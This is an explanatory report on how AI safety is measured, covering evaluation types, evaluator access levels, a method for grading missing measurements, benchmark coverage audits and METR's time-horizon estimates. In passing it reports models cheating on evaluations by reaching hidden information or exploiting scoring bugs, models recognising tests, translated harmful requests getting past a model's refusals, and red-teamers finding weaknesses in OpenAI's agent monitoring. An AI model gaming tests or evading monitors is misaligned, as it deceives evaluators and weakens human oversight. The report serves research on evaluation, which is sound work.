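# Missing safety measurements of AI systems, and who could make them

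## What is measured today, and by whom

General-purpose AI systems are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing text and software or operating a computer for a user. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable ones. Nobody can yet predict everything such a system will do by examining its internals, so developers, outside testers and governments learn about its dangers mainly by watching how it behaves. A safety measurement is an observation, made by a stated method, that supports a claim about the harm a system could do or how well a protection against that harm works. Many safety measurements are evaluations, which are planned tests of an AI system whose results inform a judgment about it.

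Someone then acts on the claim. A company may release a model or hold it back, pause a training run, or add a safeguard (a measure to prevent harm, such as refusal training, a filter or monitoring). A legislator may write a rule. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The developers thought this uncertainty was enough reason to act, although the tests had not shown that the models were dangerous in this way.

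People can also accept one claim and doubt another based on the same data. METR, a US non-profit that tests advanced models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026 was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with the company about automated research, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for it. Anyone who commissions a measurement therefore has to decide first which claim it should test.

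### Five kinds of measurement

A capability evaluation tests the most a system can do. METR's best-known result is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In December 2025, METR reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two figures differ more than tenfold, so a claim about what the model can do means little without the success rate. METR has since tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, according to its *Updates* page.

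Propensity evaluations measure what a system tends to do when it has a choice. Business Standard reported that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheating on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information that could help it complete them. A high score alone would not have shown that the model was able to find this information, or that it tended to use it instead of doing the task as set. Propensity results are harder to generalise to ordinary use than capability results, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

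Safeguard tests check the protections around a model. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its own agents, which are AI systems that act with little human supervision. METR announced in October 2026 that they had found several new vulnerabilities. Such a finding shows that the monitoring has weaknesses, but it does not by itself show what share of bad actions the monitoring would catch, which someone deciding how far to rely on it would want to know.

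Studies with human participants measure how AI systems affect people and what people can do with them. Bengio and colleagues report that in persuasion experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as content written by humans. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. Testing the model alone cannot replace an uplift study, because the outcome depends on whether people understand the help, trust it and apply it correctly.

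The last kind is a rate observed in real use, which requires counting both events and the occasions on which they could have happened. Bengio and colleagues report that tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and that a small share of these users seem to become lonelier and spend less time with other people. Even rough figures like this are rarer than one might expect. Bengio and colleagues also find that harm from AI-made scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity is limited.

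### One evaluation from start to finish

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a capability evaluation that measures how well an AI system can troubleshoot complex laboratory protocols in virology.

The evaluator first fixes the model version. This takes more than a product name, since one name can cover several settings for how long the model reasons before it answers. The blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a score as a function of the model, its settings, the harness (the software that passes tasks to the model and gives it tools) and the scoring. The evaluator can't always keep the version constant. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that providers sometimes update a model during the test period or switch to a weaker one under heavy load without notice.

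Test results also depend on the model's tools. A model with web search and a place to run code is in effect a different system from the same model without them, and the human experts in this case had the internet. Results also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training used to bring out a system's full ability in a test. If the model refuses to discuss a virus, the evaluator learns something about its safeguards but almost nothing about its knowledge. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse.

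The tasks are questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong, often with images. Their writers tried to write practical questions whose answers couldn't be found on the internet, and many depend on tacit knowledge gained through lab work.

The scoring method can decide a test's headline result. A computer check against a fixed answer is objective but brittle, while a second AI model acting as judge can follow nuance but has its own biases. The result also depends on how many attempts the system gets and how many must succeed. Suppose a system gets a question right half the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. If it needs at least one success in four attempts to pass, its chance is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If all four must succeed, the chance is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The first rule may be the relevant one for a weapons risk, where a user can try again, but it clearly isn't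 for an agent that runs a power station.

A score needs a human baseline, which is the measured time or success of skilled people on the same task. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-fields. A reader who didn't know this would probably think a model score of 40% was poor, when it means the model answers more of these questions correctly than the specialists do. The score still doesn't show that a novice could carry out the work with the model's help, which an uplift study would have to test.

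Finally, the evaluator writes a report, which should include the conditions of the test. SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days for evaluating GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations that says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

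### The organisations that measure

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that lobbies for independent verification, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. These are the ones that matter most here:

- Developers test their own models and publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release, often with little detail on how they reached them.
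- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how far AI agents can work on their own and reviews developers' risk reports; it takes no payment for this work, though companies give it model access and free usage, as METR's *Featured Research* page discloses.
- Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave.
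- Epoch AI tracks trends in AI capability, runs benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and examines what other people's benchmarks measure.
- SecureBio covers biology, and Faculty, a business of the consulting firm Accenture, is starting as a commercial evaluator at Anthropic.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, in some cases before release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.
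- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and can evaluate them itself.
- University researchers run many of the experiments with human participants and much of the work on evaluation methods.

An independent evaluator, usually called a third-party evaluator, is an organisation that tests a system it did not develop. What it can find out depends heavily on what the developer lets it see.

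### Steps of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access to a model into levels. At the lowest level, evaluators have only the public product, so they test the model and its guardrails together. Refusals can hide what the model is able to do, query limits keep samples small, and evaluators discover any dangers only after the public already has the model.

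Black-box access before release lets the evaluator question an unreleased model and read its answers. The developer can also provide a helpful-only version, with its filters switched off, or the model's written reasoning, to help the evaluator tell a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real lack of ability. The evaluator can still miss rare dangerous answers. If a model gives such an answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who draws 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing none.

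Grey-box access eases this problem because the evaluator sees the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs, and can estimate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear. The evaluator can also train the model further on chosen data, which gives a more reliable upper bound on what it could do if misused. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect and alter the model's internal states, and can sometimes uncover dangerous capabilities that questioning the model would not reveal. Each increase in access also exposes more information that a competitor or thief could use, which is the developers' standing objection. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces and on-site work could answer much of it.

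Some of the most useful evidence is outside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "outside-the-box" for access to training data, source code, logs and internal documents. It also puts helpful-only models under that heading, whereas Charnock and colleagues count them as black-box access, so an agreement between an evaluator and a developer should list each item the evaluator can access rather than rely on a label.

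The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, calls for "appropriate" access and treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues propose black-box access with minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a step-change. Actual access has been much more limited. Apollo Research and the UK institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence in early 2026 than outside evaluators had received before.

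Embedded assessors get the most access. They are third-party evaluators who work inside a developer, much as employees do, with access to internal models, data or staff. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Reuters reported that six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Without customer data, assessors under these terms cannot directly measure how often models misbehave in customers' conversations.

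Anthropic's scheme has three tiers, which differ in what evaluators can see and in their right to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), although the September announcement of the Accenture partnership had also promised employee-like access. In both upper tiers, Anthropic can still require redactions within narrow categories, and evaluators can publicly dispute them.

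In November, a separate METR study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research showed how much redactions matter. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them because the details could help others go faster. About six outsiders learned much more from this deep access, but everyone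 else had to take more on trust than METR would have liked.

### Missing evidence on AI agents

Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for some AI risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, while the evidence for others comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. They also describe a general "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Testing before release has also become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the scoring.

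The gap is most troubling for agents because they act on their own, which leaves people less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) concludes that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Its executive summary gives no figures for those rates. Lack of effort is only part of the difficulty. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results can vary for more reasons each time a test widens, from a model to a whole system to several agents together. The report's evidence ends in December 2025, when it assessed that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour.

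## How to establish that a measurement is missing

It is easy to be wrong about which measurements are missing. A developer may have the result in its files, an institute may have published it last month, or an old result may exist for models that few people still use. Each case calls for a different remedy. A funder who confuses them could spend a year building a test when asking the developer for the result would have been enough.

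### The six steps

1. State the decision. Someone has to be deciding something, such as whether to release a model, let it run without supervision or require a safeguard by law. If no possible result would change what anyone does, the measurement can wait.
2. Write the claim that the decision needs, precisely enough that it could turn out false. "The model is safe for teenagers" is too vague to test. "Fewer than one in 10,000 of its replies to teenagers who mention self-harm are ones a clinician would call dangerous" gives a population, an event and a rate.
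3. List the observations that would support or refute the claim. It helps to do this before looking at existing tests, because otherwise it is tempting to settle for whatever is available.
4. Search the public benchmarks, the developers' system cards and risk reports, and the reports of government institutes and third-party evaluators. Keep a record of the search terms, the date and the model versions that each test covered.
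5. Ask developers what they hold unpublished. The question should be narrow: have you measured this, on which models, when and how, and who may see the result?
6. Grade the gap, and enter it in a table of gaps from which someone can choose what to commission first.

The grade describes the way in which a measurement is missing, which largely determines what it would take to supply it.

| Grade | What the search finds | What would fill the gap |
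|---|---|---|
| Never made | No public example, and the developers asked have none | A new measurement, designed from the start |
| Made only by the developer | A published result from the company whose product is at stake, which no outsider has checked | An outsider with enough access to repeat it |
| Made but not published | A result that exists but that outsiders cannot read | Publication, or a confidential reading by a reviewer |
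| Made once, on models now outdated | A sound result for models that newer ones have replaced | The same test, run again |
| Made with an instrument that no longer works | A result from a test that cannot settle the claim for current models | A repaired or new test |

A test can stop working because of saturation, which happens when systems score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them or shows the upper limit of their ability. Reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, can also ruin a test.

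Some measurements fit more than one grade. For METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, for example, it makes sense to grade the published conclusions and the redacted evidence separately.

"Never made" is the hardest grade to justify, because no search can rule out a result kept private. The grade needs a dated statement, such as "we found no public example by early December 2026", and answers from the developers most likely to have a private result. If they don't answer, the searcher knows only that no public result has been found, and the grade is provisional.

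### What one large audit found

A coverage audit, which systematically compares existing tests with a list of risks, can save much of the searching. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared popular benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They read the public documents of five large developers to see which benchmarks these companies used, chose five of those benchmarks, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

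Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand, marking which of 13 capabilities and nine propensities each one tested. The team tried three language models on the same sample and used the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label all the questions. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

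It found no questions on evading human oversight, on self-replication or self-improvement, on automated AI research, or on AI systems colluding or coming into conflict with one another. It found five questions on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 31 on offensive cyber capabilities. A separate coverage study of agent benchmarks addresses collusion and conflict between AI systems.

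The zeros could be labelling errors. The model assigned about 76% of the capability labels that the experts had given. If the benchmarks had contained five questions on evading oversight, and the model had missed each with an independent chance of 24%, it would have missed all five less than once in a thousand times. This makes labelling errors a less likely explanation, but the 76% is an overall figure. The sample of 597 questions probably contained few or no examples of the rarest capabilities, so it can't show how well the model would have recognised them.

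I would expect the zeros to be right anyway, for a simpler reason.

The six benchmarks are sets of written questions, mostly about knowledge and reasoning, so no one would expect them to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. An evaluator tests for that by giving an agent a computer and watching what it does.

The audit by Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, some of which bear on AI research. It also did not cover agent tests by government institutes. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers commission specialised and often confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which the audit did not cover either. The audit gives good grounds for thinking that these popular question sets cannot support a claim about loss of control, but because of these omissions it does not establish that nobody has tested for it.

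### Many questions, little coverage

People often mistake the number of questions or benchmarks for coverage, and the same data show why this is wrong. Of the roughly 56,000 questions on discriminatory bias in the six benchmarks, 96.4% come from one benchmark, BBQ. It tests for stereotypes about nine protected characteristics, mostly as people in Western countries understand them. Because its questions are built in the same way, they miss the same kinds of bias, so for this purpose they are closer to one instrument than to thousands.

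The audit's totals need the same caution. Prandi and colleagues grouped the capabilities and propensities under four large risks and counted 88.2% of all questions as covering harmful manipulation. Most of these questions are labelled as tests of hallucination, meaning a model's tendency to state false things as fact. Most of those are ordinary exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, where the audit treats a wrong answer as a hallucination. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, concern manipulation, persuasion or deception itself. The audit assigns 844 questions to loss of control, but 813 of them are labelled "misalignment" and mostly test knowledge of ethical theories, which leaves 31 questions with other labels.

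Adding benchmarks does not necessarily help. For *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks by hand and sorted them by how well people already understood the risks they test. They found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks with triggers fixed in advance, such as a set list of prompts meant to get past a model's refusals. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that people already anticipate. Five test for problems that researchers had documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treated as safety problems, and two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

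The 210 benchmarks also use similar methods. In 143, the model gets one message and gives one reply, so they can't detect a problem that develops over a long conversation. The main result of 166 is a pass or fail rate, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends rather than precise measurements, which seems right given how much judgment the sorting takes. A count also gives equal weight to a benchmark that every developer runs and one that hardly anybody has used.

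Even a relevant benchmark may measure only part of what a claim needs. In one test, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of harmful requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism. These rates are similar, but people ask for the two things at very different rates. Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by the share of such requests in a collection of real chats:

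- sexual content: (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0115, or about 1.15% of all queries;
- violence or extremism: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12% of all queries.

The estimated exposure differs almost tenfold, though the figures are rough because the chats are not a representative sample of users. Someone who needs to make a claim about exposure should list the frequency of requests among the required observations, and most safety benchmarks don't supply it.

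### Unpublished measurements

The other common error is to assume that an unpublished measurement was never made. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, has a table showing which results the developers of seven well-known models reported on nine benchmarks for safety and related concerns. Most of the 63 cells are empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the nine benchmarks. By contrast, almost all the developers report results on the main capability benchmarks.

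A developer may have run a test even where the table has an empty cell. One of the nine benchmarks, WMDP, measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The developers that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 acted on their own tests, whether or not they reported a WMDP score. Stanford HAI says more broadly that developers do test internally but rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Many of the empty cells may therefore deserve the grade "made but not published", and the searcher has to ask the developers to find out which. No one should credit a developer with a measurement that it has not described.

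Research papers are an even less direct guide to what people have measured. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It identified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. Across the full collection, only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-risk areas of use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. It found no papers on addiction to AI systems or on people forming relationships with them.

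These numbers are good evidence that researchers paid little attention to AI in real use, but weaker evidence that measurements were missing. The collection excludes system cards, where developers publish many of their tests. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords to find papers on high-risk areas. Their keywords for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search would miss a paper on diagnosis that used none of these words.

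They also used language models for some of the sorting. When they asked two models what share of the papers on testing dealt substantively with AI after release, the answers ranged from about 15% to 35%. Both models left many papers unclassified, and one assigned most of its unclassified papers to the pre-release group only after further prompting.

The search also ended in March 2025, so some of the gaps it found may have closed. Stanford HAI describes INTIMA, a benchmark that uses 368 prompts to test how models respond to people who treat them as companions. The finding that nobody studies such relationships is therefore out of date, although INTIMA doesn't measure how the relationships affect people.

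### Harms that are not on the list

A coverage audit checks only the risks on its list, so if the EU's Code of Practice omits a harm, an audit based on the Code will not show that measurements of that harm are missing. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) makes this argument about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find inputs that produce unsafe outputs. Automated attackers now find more weaknesses than human ones on standard benchmarks, and at lower cost, but they search only for harms that the benchmark's makers chose in advance. Noticing that a harm is missing from the benchmark usually takes someone who knows a setting where it occurs.

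Cryptography provides a precedent. For years, specialists judged systems mainly by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and weak human procedures.

Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on languages, giving harmful requests from an established benchmark to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gave no unsafe responses to 75 requests in English, so a test only in English would have found no problem. Gaikwad then machine-translated the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and the model gave unsafe responses to 35 of the 375 translated requests, or 9.3%.

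In this experiment, another model labelled the responses, and no native speakers checked them. The 375 requests are 75 requests in five translations, not 375 independent trials, so the reported significance test (p = 0.0013) probably overstates the strength of the evidence. Still, there were at least five unsafe responses in each of the five languages. The experiment shows that the choice of language can hide a failure, but because the harms came from an existing list, it does not directly show that a whole category of harm is missing.

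Gaikwad accepts that it helps when people report overlooked harms after release and developers add them to their tests. The much higher 79% success rate that Yong and colleagues reported for attacks on GPT-4 in 2023 may partly reflect weaknesses that developers have since fixed, although the two studies tested different models. For a decision today, that 79% would get the grade "made once, on models now outdated". But incident reports also have a language bias. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, is skewed towards English-language media. A searcher can reduce this problem by asking people who use AI in other languages and settings to add to the list of observations before the search begins.

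### One claim through all six steps

A legislator's adviser might use the claim "this model could work unsupervised for a month" to decide whether the law should require stricter containment for models that can do this. The adviser would need to know what the model can do at its best. A company deciding whether to leave the model in charge of its software would need a different claim, about how reliably the model works and what it does when something goes wrong.

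The wording needs tightening, because "a month" could mean a month of running time or the amount of work a person does in a month. An agent might finish a month of human work in a day, or run for a month and achieve nothing. A full-time working month is about 170 hours, so a testable version would be "Given software projects that take a skilled engineer about 170 hours, the model completes at least half of them, with nobody correcting it or answering its questions."

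Completed projects of that length would support the claim if skilled people had done the same projects for comparison and someone had inspected the work as well as the score. Repeated failures would count against it if the evaluators had given the model good tools and a serious chance to succeed. Success on short tasks would not be enough. If a project had 170 stages and the model had an independent 99% chance of completing each one, it would finish the whole project only about 18% of the time (0.99¹⁷⁰). Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so the true rate may be higher, but nobody can tell how much higher from short tasks alone.

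In the public search, question benchmarks provide almost no evidence, since Prandi and colleagues found only five questions on autonomy among nearly 195,000. METR's time horizons are much closer to what we need to test the claim. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeatedly found ways to score well without completing the tasks. The estimates of its time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, and METR did not treat them as robust. That range runs from less than two working days to more than a month and a half of work, so the result is consistent with the claim being either true or false.

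The adviser should then ask developers about their own use of the model: the longest project it has finished without help, how many similar attempts failed, and what counted as help. One impressive success doesn't show how often the model succeeds unless the developer also discloses the failures. Outside evaluators who have worked inside a company may also know of relevant results, even if they can't publish them.

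For GPT-5.6 Sol, the public evidence fits the grade "made with an instrument that no longer works". If a developer has counted its successes and failures on month-long projects, "made but not published" would be more accurate. "Never made" would be wrong for long autonomous work in general, because evaluators have begun to test it. But rerunning METR's June test on a newer model would be a poor use of money unless someone first added longer tasks and made the scoring harder to exploit.

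## Autonomous work that lasts weeks or months

METR added much longer tasks to its tests in November 2026. According to press reports, the best public models can now finish work that takes a person about a week. This is well short of the month the legislator's adviser wanted to know about. The estimate also depends on choices about tasks, people and curve-fitting, which a funder should understand before paying for a better estimate.

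### How METR estimates a time horizon

These steps come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results:

1. Collect tasks of many lengths. Most of METR's are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. Time skilled people on them. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions as the AI agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long.
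3. Run the model. METR adjusts the agent's tools and setup on a small separate set of tasks, then has the agent attempt each main task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures. The curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two counts the same as going from ten hours to 20.
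5. Read off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

If a task takes a person time t, the model's predicted chance of completing it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

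Both formulas are equivalent to those in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples its tasks and attempts, refits the curve each time and measures how much the horizon varies.

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

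METR also counts a task as long only if later steps depend on what the worker learned from earlier ones, as when an engineer debugs a system and each fix exposes a new fault. By this standard, a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Anyone who commissions month-long tasks should insist on this dependence between steps, since it is easy to make a task look long by stringing short ones together.

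### Why nobody has a 99% horizon

The 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, are enough to fix its whole curve. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so:

- 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β)
- 1/β = ln(289/27) / ln 4 ≈ 1.71, which makes β about 0.58

At 99%, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, and the same curve gives:

- 289 × (1/99)^1.71 ≈ 0.11 minutes, or about 7 seconds

The data cannot support a literal reading of this, which would mean that someone who needs Opus 4.5 to succeed 99 times out of 100 should only give it tasks that take a person 7 seconds or less. Two numbers define the entire curve, so results at one end change the estimates at the other. METR showed this with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by pretending that it had succeeded at every attempt on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while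 its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

The 99% figure is also very sensitive to the slope. METR found that reasonable alternative curves could raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to a factor of two. If the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 were 54 minutes instead of 27, the formula would give a 99% horizon of 67 seconds, ten times the current figure.

Another problem is the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Longer tasks were hardly any harder between about 2 and 30 minutes, though the assumption held fairly well elsewhere. The 27-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 falls within this range, where a small change in the success rate could change the estimated horizon a lot.

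An evaluator would need far more tasks to measure a 99% horizon directly. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original time-horizon paper, estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. With 300 tasks, an agent that is 99% reliable would fail about three and an agent that is 98% reliable would fail about six, which is barely enough to tell them apart. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If faults made 2% of them impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

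### How the January 2026 suite reached its limit

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours.

The extra tasks helped for a while. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose slightly, from 289 to 320 minutes, and the top of its confidence interval fell from about 21 hours to about 12. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that a few weeks later METR tested Opus 4.6 and got a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. An evaluator can find a model's upper limit only with tasks that the model fails, and too few of those were left.

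With so few hard tasks, a handful can decide the result. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of five machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. Even so, another equally reasonable choice of tasks would have given a much shorter horizon.

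Errors in the recorded times for humans to complete the tasks probably made the longest horizons too high, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length someone overestimated. METR's best guess was that correcting for this would cut the horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

By the end of February even TH1.1 was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

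### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

Reward hacking makes an upper limit even harder to find. A 2025 METR post describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's setup. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them, and their answers showed awareness that users would not want them.

An evaluator who catches a model cheating has to decide how to score the run. Suppose an agent attempts ten 20-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%, which suggests a 50% horizon of less than 20 hours. The rate is 80% if cheating counts as success, or 67% (four of six) if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating, and both rates suggest a horizon of more than 20 hours.

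This choice is why METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270.

A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised should count cheating as failure, because the work has not been done. That rule is less suitable for judging how dangerous a model is, because a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly, and counting the run as a failure can make it look less capable than it is. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. METR changed or removed some tasks for this reason when it built TH1.1. It also uses language models and keywords to search runs for signs of cheating, and has several people review the results. This review will get more expensive as runs get longer.

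### The November 2026 update

METR published results from its newer, longer suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The second half of the title is METR's main caveat about the results.

METR's update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment.

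"About a working week" is a newspaper's paraphrase of a statistical estimate, and presumably refers to the usual 50% success rate. Before using it in a decision, an adviser should check the confidence interval and how many of the new long tasks people have actually completed. The places to look are the appendices to METR's post on difficulty estimation and baselining, and on diagnostics.

The growth rate of METR's time horizon is probably more dependable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.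 AI wrote practically all the code for this reanalysis, so someone should repeat it before relying on the exact figures. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

A factor of 2.3 either way puts a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. That range is far too wide for a decision about one model. It matters less for a forecast, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress. If the trend continued, a 40-hour horizon would grow to 170 hours, a full working month, in about seven and a half months. A legislator could therefore reasonably prepare for month-long horizons during 2027, although nobody has yet measured one.

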